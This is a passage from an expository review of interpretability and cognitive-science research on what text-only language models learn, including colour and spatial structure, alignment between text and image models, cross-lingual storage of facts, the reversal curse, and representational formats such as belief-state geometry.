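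The models in these experiments stated what they had inferred, so the knowledge could be expressed in words even though no training sentence expressed it. The results also depend on stated knowledge, because a model can recognise Paris from its distances to other cities only if it already knows roughly where Paris is. The training was unusually favourable, with thousands of documents about a handful of hidden facts, whereas ordinary text is much messier. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety. GPT-3.5 had also been trained further as an assistant, so it isn't a text-only model in the strict sense.

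### Colour and direction

Colour is a harder test for text-only models, because people learn about it by looking. Abdou and colleagues compared three such models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. For each of 18 common colour words, they averaged the positions of the samples that people had given that name. They then took the models' vectors for the same words from hundreds of simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red".

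They first tested whether words with similar vectors also name similar-looking colours. In BERT's best layer, the rank correlation on these sentences was 0.24. This means that if you take two pairs of colours, BERT's vectors and the colour space rank the same pair as more alike roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation is weak, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

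The second comparison used a linear map from the vectors to the colour space. With BERT's vectors, the map explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than in a control task with randomly reassigned colours. The figure for ELECTRA was 78. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large models encode the colour space markedly better than simple word counts do, but on this measure the gap is small. Counts of which words appear next to or near each colour word scored between 70 and 72. Most of the colour structure that a linear map can recover is therefore available in quite crude statistics of the text.

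In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model can use such structure. They represented directions in text as grids of zeros, each containing a single 1, and colours as the numerical codes computers use for them. In the prompt, they gave GPT-3 examples of some concepts, such as north and east, and then asked about others, such as south and west.

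Many web pages have tables that pair colour names with codes, so GPT-3 could have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the test in rotated worlds. If every direction turns by 90 degrees, the memorised answers are wrong, but south is still opposite north. In a third version, they assigned the names at random, which destroys such relations too. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on concepts missing from its examples.

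| Domain | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms, such as left and top | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

The scores are low, even though "red" was accepted for "deep tuscan red". But rotation barely reduced them, while random assignment cut them by at least half. Memorised pairs can't explain that difference. As with the three towns, the text fixes the shape of the triangle, and a little extra information would fix which way it faces. GPT-2 models, the largest about a hundredth of GPT-3's size, never got more than 14% right in any domain.

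This is weaker evidence of unstated knowledge than the hidden cities, though. Many sentences state that south is the opposite of north, or that navy is a dark blue, and GPT-3 may have relied on those. Performance also varied substantially from one spatial structure to another when *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 models navigation tasks in words.

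### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but in time it can predict one islander's replies so well that it cuts the cable and takes his place.

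The octopus handles small talk smoothly. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can send an encouraging reply, because it has seen such replies to her inventions before. Then she writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help her, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment sees only the expressions, so it has nothing to learn the relation from, however many messages it intercepts.

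Piantadosi and Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that reference isn't the whole of meaning. The word "unicorn" means something even though unicorns don't exist. They hold that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts, and that a model could learn such relations from text. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2024) places them among those who think that language models have "inferential" but not "referential" semantics.

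A model can work out the angle at Brill from the distances between the three towns, whether or not its word "Brill" refers to a real place. Bender and Koller could deny that the model understands the word, and Piantadosi and Hill could say that it understands part of it, but they could all accept that the text never stated the angle. The octopus argument is about reference, so it doesn't rule out unstated knowledge.

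The bear example is also less conclusive than it seems. The octopus fails partly because the islanders had never discussed bears. A model trained on the web has processed a lot of text about bears, sticks and rope, so it might give excellent advice, but Bender and Koller could still say that it doesn't know what a bear is. Patel and Pavlick suggest that a few examples might be enough to connect a text-only model's concepts to the world. But their grids and colour codes are also text, so a defender of the octopus argument need not accept that the examples make this connection.

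### Comparing text models with image models

Li and colleagues offer their experiment as evidence against the view that language models have no model of the world. They argue that if a language model and an image model arrange concepts in similar ways, both must be modelling the world, because they learn from separate data and the only thing the two sets of data share is the world they come from.

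The researchers tested 14 language models and 14 image models. For each concept, they averaged an image model's vectors over many pictures of it, and a language model's vectors for its name over sentences from Wikipedia. They then looked for the rotation that best aligned one set of vectors with the other. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so it can align the two sets well only if they already have a similar shape. They fitted the rotation on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest.

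Out of 79,059 words and phrases, the 100 nearest to the picture's position included a correct name about 64% of the time for the best combinations. A baseline that used only word length and frequency reached 0.6%. Larger language models generally did better. The match is rough, however, since the nearest ten included a correct name for at most about one concept in five. One picture of a palm tree landed near "royal palm" and "oil palm", but also near "palazzo" and "palings", which share their first letters with "palm" but little of its meaning.

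The argument from separate data is weaker for ResNets, the image models that matched best. They were trained to sort pictures into named categories, so human concepts had already shaped how they arranged pictures. MAE models are the fairer test because they learn from pictures alone, by filling in missing patches. They matched worst, but still did far better than the baselines.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained on images and those trained on text are converging on one statistical model of reality. They treat pictures and text as different projections of the same underlying events, and suggest that models recover more of those events as they improve. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

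Huh and colleagues mainly measure how far two models agree on which items are similar. For a captioned photograph of a harbour, the image model finds the most similar photographs, the language model finds the most similar captions, and the score is the share of items on both lists. On pictures and captions from Wikipedia, language models that predicted text better also matched image models more closely. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that different senses may carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

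The most damaging criticism so far is statistical. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can appear more alike even when they have nothing in common. Many measures compare the overall arrangement of two sets of points. On these measures, unrelated models score higher as the number of entries in each vector grows relative to the number of items compared. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with more layers therefore have more chances of a lucky match, with 144 for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

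The remedy is to shuffle the items, so that each picture has the wrong caption, and repeat the comparison many times to find the score that chance alone would produce. After this correction, the convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about how far away they are. The neighbour measure was less affected by the problem from the start, because its chance score does not depend on the size of the vectors. For k neighbours among n items, that score is k/(n − 1), or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items.

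Huh and colleagues' main observation relied on the neighbour measure, so it still holds in a narrower form. Gröger and colleagues say they are refining the earlier findings rather than contradicting them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models has appeared only on the neighbour measure.

Philosophical critics doubt that the hypothesis is clear enough to assess. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure, but objects that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events in the world, because such a distribution isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures can't determine what a state represents. Several descriptions may fit the same state, as with the chess network's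 knight, and two models that share the state will match regardless of which description is right.

A text-only model learns only from text, so anything it has in common with an image model must have come from that text. People who could see wrote most of it, and their descriptions preserved some of the structure of what they saw. A match between the two models is therefore evidence about what information text contains.

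Image models can likewise learn facts about objects that pictures don't directly show. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, trained probes to predict properties of objects from the vectors of different models. Image models that had never processed text did about as well as language models, even on properties such as what an object is for. They could learn this without text because pictures contain clues to an object's use, just as sentences contain clues to its appearance.

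Text-only models can also use what they have learned to process images. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studies a system in which a single linear layer connects an image model trained without text to GPT-J, a text-only model. Only that layer was trained on captioned pictures, and GPT-J's weights stayed fixed. When decoded as words, the layer's output was no closer to the picture's content than random vectors were, so the translation into words must have happened inside GPT-J.

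Schwettmann and colleagues found individual GPT-J neurons that responded to particular things in the pictures, such as horses. Disabling up to 6,400 of the most influential neurons cut the probability of the caption's main noun by 80% on average, while disabling the same number of random neurons in the same layers hardly changed it. GPT-J had evidently developed states from text alone that it could also use for pictures, but the linear layer had to be trained on captioned pictures to produce those states.

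### Sensory and bodily concepts

Text conveys some aspects of a concept better than others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales were not directly about the senses, such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how much people experience a thing through a sense such as smell, or through movements of a body part such as the torso. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the non-sensory scales, less close on the sensory scales, and least close on the movement scales.

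Xu and colleagues used the agreement between one person and another as a benchmark. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, the two models not trained on images, showed no sign of falling short of it in 6 of 14 comparisons on the non-sensory scales. They fell short in all 22 comparisons on the sensory and movement scales.

The decline is steadier in some models than in others. When Xu and colleagues compared how the ratings grouped words, the OpenAI models' similarity to people fell by about 0.02 from the non-sensory to the sensory scales, and by about 0.2 from the sensory to the movement scales. Google's models fell by more than 0.2 at the first step and showed no significant drop at the second. The ratings are also answers to questions, so they may capture only part of what a model has learned about a concept.

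Perhaps text contains little about how things smell or how it feels to move. In line with this, GPT-4 and Gemini, which also trained on images, were closer to people on scales related to vision than GPT-3.5 and PaLM were. But these models differ in many other ways, so a fairer test would compare a text model with the same model after training on images.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared text-only models with counterparts also trained on images. They used questions such as whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Across four pairs of models, training on images raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. The best of the 30 models they tested scored 69%, against 86% for people, and nearly all did worst on the visual questions. Pictures ought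 to supply much of the information those questions require, so when a text-only model fails them, the cause may not be that its text lacked the information.

In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025), Qin, Varghese and colleagues found that training on images mainly improved the use of knowledge that the text-only model already had. They compared seven pairs of models, each with a text-only version and a version also trained on images. They tested knowledge of categories, such as a dog being a mammal and an animal. In most pairs, the two versions did about equally well when asked directly whether one thing is a kind of another, and the text and image versions arranged the categories in almost the same way. But in six of the seven pairs, the version trained on images was better at answering questions about a scene described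 in words when the word was "dog" in the description and "animal" in the question.

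## Knowledge that stays the same across languages and wordings

Some models failed when a description used the word "dog" and the question used "animal" instead. Asking the question in another language is a harder test of the same kind. A model given a fact in English may be unable to state it in Arabic. If it can, it may be using one stored state for both languages or a separate state for each.

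### One store or a copy for each language

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Suppose this fact appears E times in a model's English training text and A times in its Arabic training text. If the model stores the fact once for both languages, and questions in either language retrieve it equally well, then accuracy on Arabic questions about it depends only on the total, E + A. If the model stores a separate copy for each language, that accuracy depends only on A.

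The two hypotheses therefore predict different values for one ratio. Take many facts with different numbers of exposures, and fit the line

accuracy in Arabic = α + β₁A + β₂E

The ratio β₂/β₁ measures how much an exposure in English counts relative to one in Arabic. It is 1 if the two languages fully share a store of knowledge and 0 if they have separate copies. Gaber and colleagues average this ratio over both directions and call the result the cross-lingual equivalence score.

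Another test is to take a question the model already answers correctly in both languages and edit the fact using English prompts. The Arabic answer should change too if the model has a single store for the fact, and stay the same if it has a separate copy for each language. However, an edit can miss the store altogether, as the "toothache" edit to GPT-2 XL may have done, so an unchanged Arabic answer is weaker evidence for separate copies than a changed one is for a single store.

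A model might also fall between the two hypotheses, with a single store of knowledge that it can't use when asked in Arabic, perhaps because it doesn't recognise the Arabic spelling of a name. The teaching test can't distinguish this model from one that has a separate store for each language and nothing in the Arabic one.

### Moving a concept between translation prompts

The best evidence for a shared state comes from patching. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations followed by a new word to translate. In a typical pair, one prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The researchers copied the vector at the last position of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded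 the model's answer.

With the patch at layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 it answered "limone", Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 17 it answered "libro", Italian for "book". Patching at layers 12 to 16 changed the language but not the concept, so the vector at the last position evidently encoded the output language several layers before it encoded the concept.

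To change the concept but not the language, Dumas and colleagues instead patched at the word to be translated. They replaced its vector at a chosen layer and every later one. When the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". When it began later, the patch failed because the needed information from that word had already reached the last position.

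This shows that concept and output language can vary separately, but the model could still have a German version of "book" and some machinery for turning German concepts into Chinese words. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept across several languages. Suppose the vector for "book" in language i is a common part plus a language part, c + lᵢ. The average over k languages is then

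(1/k) Σ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/k) Σ lᵢ

so the common part survives at full strength while the language parts blur together. If there is no common part, the average should be a muddle that the model can't translate.

Researchers averaged a model's activations over prompts whose input words were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and patched the result into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The model became more likely to give the right Chinese word than when they patched in activations from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages produced no such gain. The other models they tested, including Llama 2 70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B, also improved when the average covered several languages.

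The experiment has two weaknesses. First, Chinese was one of the five input languages as well as the output language, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model had to produce. Second, separate translators might also produce the right word from an average. If each one responds in proportion to its own language's version of "book", five at one-fifth strength would still together favour the right word. Dumas and colleagues expected the translators to interfere with one another, but whether they do depends on how the model combines them.

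A follow-up experiment avoids the problem with Chinese. The researchers patched averaged vectors into a prompt that asks for a dictionary definition. When the definitions were in French, none of the source prompts contained French. By an automatic similarity measure, the definitions were about as close to real dictionary entries as those the model wrote when it saw the word itself, or slightly closer.

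Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, and none specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The sum c + lᵢ is probably also an idealisation. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for the differences between eight European languages at the input and output stages of three models. After they corrected for correlations in the vocabulary, most of these directions were close to perpendicular, but those for related languages overlapped. Changing one language's part of a vector may therefore alter another's.

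A shared state for "book" is also not the same as a shared store of facts about books. On facts, Dumas and colleagues point to parallel work by Fierro and colleagues, who found that models handle large parts of factual recall the same way regardless of language.

### Is the shared state English?

An internal state that a model uses for several languages could still represent a word in just one of them. Before the patching study, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had applied the logit lens to Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, using the same kind of translation prompt. Whatever languages the prompt used, the middle layers decoded to the English word, and the word in the output language appeared only near the final layers.

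In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer, 大 ("big"). The researchers then swapped the activation's components along the "big" and "bigger" directions with its components along the "long" and "longer" directions, leaving the rest unchanged. Claude then answered 长 ("long").

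The directions with English labels therefore helped produce the Chinese answer. The lens also showed "Chinese", perhaps as a record of the language to answer in. The paper suggests that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English'" in its middle layers. This is one example from a model that isn't text-only, but it agrees with what Wendler and colleagues saw in Llama 2.

Both findings fit two different accounts. The model may convert the question into something like English words, work with those, and translate the result. Or it may use an inner code that belongs to no particular language, which the lenses label in English. A lens can describe an activation only by ranking tokens, and the Jacobian lens covers only words that are a single token. In a model trained mostly on English, the nearest token to a neutral concept of bigness will usually be "big". The swap doesn't show which account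 is right, because the direction for the word "big" and the direction for the neutral concept may be largely the same. Dumas and colleagues take Wendler's results as evidence for a neutral code.

The two accounts lead to different predictions where English makes fewer distinctions than other languages. French uses "savoir" for knowing facts and "connaître" for knowing people, and Spanish likewise uses "saber" and "conocer", but English uses "know" for both. If a model translates from French to Spanish through an English-like state, both French verbs lead to the same "know", and the model has to choose the Spanish verb from the context. A neutral code could preserve the difference. A researcher could test this by patching in the vector for one French verb or the other, keeping the context fixed, and checking whether the Spanish verb changes to match.

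Even if a model stored shared knowledge in a code that favored no particular language, that would not show that the knowledge is non-linguistic. Scholars across Europe shared Latin, which was still a language. Similarly, a model could use a single record about Paris for every language, and that record could still be structured like a sentence.

### Facts that stay in one language

Facts often don't transfer between languages, although concepts such as "book" seem to do so easily. The ECLeKTic benchmark (Goldman and colleagues, 2025) tests this with subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of its 12 languages. A model succeeds if it can answer questions about such a subject in the other languages (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, 2026). *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar,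 Ansell and Cohn, 2026) reports that three large open models that reason before answering scored between 21% and 28% on the benchmark.

These low scores are hard to interpret by themselves. A model may fail because it never learned the fact in any language, and it may succeed because some other website covered the subject in the language of the question. To rule out these possibilities, researchers have to control the training text.

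In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued training it on Persian. They removed from the Persian text every sentence that named the subject of any of their 500 test facts. If the model could then answer in Persian that Einstein died in Princeton, it must have learned this in English or guessed. Each question offered the right answer and four plausible wrong ones, such as other cities.

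Of the facts that the model answered correctly in English, it also answered 39.9% correctly in Persian. Before any Persian training, the English model scored 26.0% on all the facts in Persian, which Oji and colleagues treat as the floor. On the facts it answered correctly in English, it scored 27.5%, which is the fairer comparison. If the later model guessed at that rate on every fact that had not carried over, then the share t that did carry over satisfies

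t + (1 − t) × 0.275 = 0.399

and t is about 17%. This is a rough estimate, since some of the correct English answers must also have been guesses.

With the full Persian text, the model scored 59.7% on the same measure. Removing a similar amount of text that didn't mention the subjects or answers left the score about the same (61.6%), so the loss of relevant sentences caused the drop. Removing only sentences that mention both the subject and the answer lowered the score to 48.9%. The remaining text probably still contained clues, such as a name and a city in neighbouring sentences. Facts also carried over better when their subjects were common in English. Scores stayed near the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and reached 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million.

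The result is strong evidence against the two languages fully sharing one store of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model keeps a separate copy for each language. When Oji and colleagues removed the sentences, they also removed the Persian spelling of each name. The model may have known about Einstein but been unable to tell that the Persian name referred to him. When they put the names back in neutral sentences in another version, the score fell to 35.6%. But those sentences reveal nothing about the people named, so they also give the model little help in identifying them.

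### Two copies of English

Persian and English differ in script, grammar and subject matter, and any of these differences could hinder the transfer of knowledge between them. Gaber and colleagues removed all such differences by training models on two copies of English. The copies had the same grammar and were divided into tokens in the same way, but they shared no tokens. For example, token 17 in one copy was token 65,553 in the other. The researchers added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, with each fact shown up to 1,000 times in each copy, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

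| Languages in training | Parameters | Cross-lingual equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English | 360 million | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English | 7 billion | −1.5% |
| Two copies, with 20% of each embedding shared | 360 million | 8.6% |
| Two copies, with 50% of each embedding shared | 360 million | 82.7% |

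The slightly negative scores are best treated as zero. Even after a model had read a thousand times in one copy that Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, it had learned nothing it could use in the other copy.

This may be because the next token in training always comes from the same copy as the tokens before it, so the model can predict both copies well without matching token 17 to its counterpart in the other copy. The embeddings support this explanation. A linear map could largely align the two copies' embeddings, so they had similar shapes, but matching tokens did not have similar vectors. Giving each pair of matching tokens the same embedding at the start raised the score to 78.6%, but the pairs drifted apart during training.

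Real languages have links that the two copies lack, such as shared digits, names and pages that mix languages. For English and Arabic, these links weren't enough. Gaber and colleagues then replaced each Arabic word with an English one and kept the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the smaller model's score from 0.9% to 12.6%, and the same treatment of Russian raised it from 1.9% to 23.3%. When they shuffled the Arabic dictionary so that the English words had the wrong meanings, the score was 3.0%, and when they spelled Arabic in Latin letters, it was −0.3%. So it helps when words with the same meaning share tokens. But even with the correct dictionary, an English exposure was worth far less than an Arabic one, so separate tokens are only part of the problem.

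The facts in this experiment were simple, and the models were small by current standards. A straight line is also a crude fit, since accuracy rises quickly with the first exposures and slowly after that. Even so, the contrast with the patching results is striking, and frequency is the most likely explanation. The word for "book" appears in a wide variety of contexts in every language, so training has many chances to give its translations a shared representation, whereas Cultramive appears only in a limited set of documents. A model can have one state for an everyday concept and still store facts about an obscure name under the spelling used in its training text.

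Much larger models show a similar pattern. Bandarkar and colleagues analysed how five reasoning models answered questions about local knowledge from around the world, controlling for each model's ability and its reading comprehension in the language of the question. Accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question was in the same script as the language the fact came from. After accounting for script, they found no significant difference based on whether the two languages were related, or even the same. However, questions across scripts may also be harder because rare names often have no settled spelling in a foreign script.

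### Stored but out of reach

When a model fails to recall a fact in one language, the fact may still be in its weights. Researchers can test this by giving the model a hint that contains no part of the answer. Bandarkar and colleagues began three models' reasoning with the name of the question's subject in its original language. Compared with the same opening without the name, this narrowed the accuracy gap between same-script and cross-script questions from about 6.5 percentage points to 5. Failure to recognise names therefore accounts for some of the gap, but most of it remained.

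Diskind and colleagues instead had models search through other languages. One test used general facts that Wikipedia covers in every language the questions were asked in. Models were right 55% of the time when they answered directly and 62% when they reasoned in the language of the question. When they first considered where the fact came from and then reasoned in a language of their choice, they reached 70% with the same number of tokens. On ECLeKTic, reasoning in the question's language improved on direct answers by 6 percentage points, and letting models choose the language improved on them by 15.

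More attempts in the original language didn't close the gap. On the general facts, a majority vote over 13 attempts in the question's language was right 61% of the time, compared with 75% for 13 attempts in languages the model chose. The models had no access to outside information, so the additional correct answers must have come from their weights. In many of the original failures, therefore, the model had the knowledge but didn't retrieve it.

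A model with a Japanese copy of a fact and no English one could also succeed by translating the question into Japanese, so the facts need not be in a shared store. If every language had equal access to one store, reasoning should help no more when the language changes than when it stays the same. These results show that a model can have a fact but struggle to recall it in some languages. They fit a single store that some languages access poorly as well as they fit separate copies. Editing could help decide between these explanations. A researcher would choose facts that a model can state directly in both languages, edit them in Japanese, and see whether the English answers change.

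Skills also depend on the language of a prompt. Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, had three small open models play games against themselves, with each side instructed in a different language. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from piles, and a simple calculation on the pile sizes gives the winning move. In Arabic and Hebrew, two of the models mentioned this strategy much less often and played worse. When they did mention it, it was mostly in the few games where the model had switched to the Latin script partway through its reasoning.

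The model Gemma 4 played noughts and crosses worst with German instructions, when it lost more games than it won, by a margin of 22% of all games. When it was given German instructions but reasoned in English, it won more than it lost by a margin of 20%, close to the 25% with English throughout. Most of the difference therefore arose in reasoning rather than in reading the board. Changing the language of reasoning helped much less in a simple form of poker, so the same explanation doesn't hold for every game.

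### When a model knows only one language

If a model has learned only one language, researchers can still run the same tests by varying only the wording. They can teach the model a fact in one wording and ask for it in another, edit the fact using one wording and check whether the change carries over to others, or average the activations for several paraphrases and patch the result into a new prompt.

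The best-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it usually knew that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Models trained further on invented facts of the form "A is B" did no better than chance at giving A when asked about B. But models could reverse the statement when it was in the prompt.

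The usual explanation for the reversal curse is the training loss. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to produce the mother's name after the son's, but not the son's name after the mother's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically, for simplified models, that strengthening the link from A to B need not strengthen the link from B to A. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) propose a deeper cause, that a model represents a person differently when it reads the name than when it has to produce it. If they are right, the reversal curse resembles the failure between the two copies of English, since in both cases the model doesn't connect two representations of the same thing.

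But the reversal curse is weak evidence for separate copies, because a model that stored each fact once but could search only by subject would show the same pattern. A printed phone book works this way. It lists each number once, and you can look up Ann Smith's number however the request is phrased, but the book is almost useless for finding out whose number you have. Paraphrases are the better test of whether one state serves every wording, because reversing a question changes the information requested, while paraphrasing it changes only the words.

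Most paraphrases are too easy a test, though, because they repeat the important words. "Who founded Cultramive?" and "Cultramive's founder was" both contain the company's name, so a model could answer both by associating particular tokens. The experiment with two copies of English suggests that models may rely mostly on shared tokens in such cases. A better test would use expressions with the same meaning but no tokens in common, such as "iron" and "Fe" or "twelve" and "12". A researcher could teach the model new facts using one expression and ask for them using the other. Success would show that the knowledge doesn't depend on a particular wording, but the model's internal state could still use English categories, and researchers couldn't check this in a model with no second language.

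## Knowledge stored in a form unlike sentences

An internal state that a model uses for both "iron" and "Fe" may still be structured like a sentence. Its format depends on how its parts combine and how the rest of the network uses them, which researchers have to establish separately.

### Sentences and maps

Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) is the best-known defence of the view that thinking uses an inner language, whose separable symbols combine by rules. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later argued that this explains why the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann, because both thoughts use the same three symbols in a different order.

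The philosopher Elisabeth Camp asked in *Thinking with maps* (2007) whether thought could occur in maps as well as in sentences. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, she identifies four features of sentence-like structure. Such a structure combines a few discrete elements at a time. It is general, so almost any predicate can go with almost any subject. It is asymmetrical, so swapping the names in "Ann loves Bob" changes the meaning. It is recursive, so one combination can become part of another, as in "Cy believes that Ann loves Bob". Other formats have some of these features. A family tree has all of them except generality, because its branches can only represent descent.

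By contrast, a marker on a map always means that something is at a certain place, according to Camp. A map can't show that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun without putting that person somewhere. But a map represents many relations at once. If you add a post office to a map of 20 shops, the map also shows its distance and direction from all 20. With a list of sentences, you would have to add those facts or work them out.

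Camp recommends identifying a representation's format by looking at how users read and manipulate it, and at how changing one part affects what the whole represents. The marks on the page aren't enough to identify the format. In a neural network, the later layers take the place of users, so interventions are the natural way to test format.

John Haugeland's essay "Representational Genera", which Martin Roth summarises in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, argues that pictures and sentences differ in content as well as format. "The Earth is round" mentions an object and a property. A silhouette of the Earth gives only a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint, and connecting the two requires background knowledge. Haugeland uses "content" to mean the thing represented, exactly as it is represented. In a coarser sense, content is whatever a representation conveys about how the world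 is, and Camp accepts that an extremely long sentence could capture all the information in a map. The coarser sense is enough for asking whether a sentence could state what a vector represents.

### Storing sentences without a part for each

A format can resemble neither a sentence nor a map. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) discusses a small network that judges whether encoded sentences are true but has no separate part for each sentence. An invented network with three weights shows how this can happen. It encodes "dogs have fur" as (1, 1, 0), "fish have fur" as (1, 0, 1) and "cats have fur" as (0, 1, 1). It multiplies each entry by the matching weight, adds the results, and answers "true" if the total is positive.

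With weights of −0.5, 1.5 and −0.5, the totals are 1, −1 and 1, so the network gets all three right. Now suppose a trainer wants "fish have fur" to count as true as well, so that every sentence has a total of 1. All three weights must then be 0.5. Changing one answer changes every weight, because each weight contributes to two of the answers.

Stich later summarised the 1990 argument as showing that certain network models of belief are incompatible with the common-sense picture, in which each belief is a separate state that can have effects on its own. The example shows that a network can store the content of a sentence without storing anything structured like a sentence. But it concerns the weights, and a network that mixes its knowledge across its weights could still have separable parts in its activations, like the neuron for Barack Obama in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The three weights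 don't form a map either, since they don't place dogs closer to cats than to fish.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

Learning to predict can itself lead a network to develop a particular internal structure. For example, in the repeating sequence 0 0 1 0 0 1, the next token is 0 both just after a 1 and one step later, after 1 0. The token after that is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

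Suppose a predictor keeps only a running state, which it updates with each token. If it had the same state s after a 1 as after a 0, reading a 0 next would take it to the same new state, f(s, 0), and it would have to make the same prediction in both cases. One of those predictions would be wrong. The predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases before the difference affects the next token. A transformer could make the distinction later, because attention lets it use earlier tokens directly. After reading the next 0, it can check whether the token before it was a 1 or a 0.

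For less regular sequences, the best a predictor can do is assign probabilities to the states that the source might be in. Let η be a row of such probabilities. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j gives the probability that a source in state i produces x and moves to state j. After x appears, the new probabilities are

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

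In the 0 0 1 sequence, the source is in state A just after a 1, state B one step later and state C one step after that. A predictor that starts in the middle of the sequence has η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the next token is 0, the source has moved from A to B or from B to C. The numerator is (0, 1/3, 1/3), the denominator is 2/3, and the new belief is (0, 1/2, 1/2). A second 0 leaves only C, so the next token must be 1. A belief in this technical sense is just a list of probabilities and needn't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements.

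Three probabilities that add up to 1 pick out a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Beliefs about the 0 0 1 sequence only ever occupy five points: the three corners, the centre and the middle of one side. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a random process with three hidden states whose possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They then fitted a linear map from the network's final 64-number vectors to the correct beliefs, and the mapped vectors closely reproduced the fractal. The result held when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but when they shuffled the beliefs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

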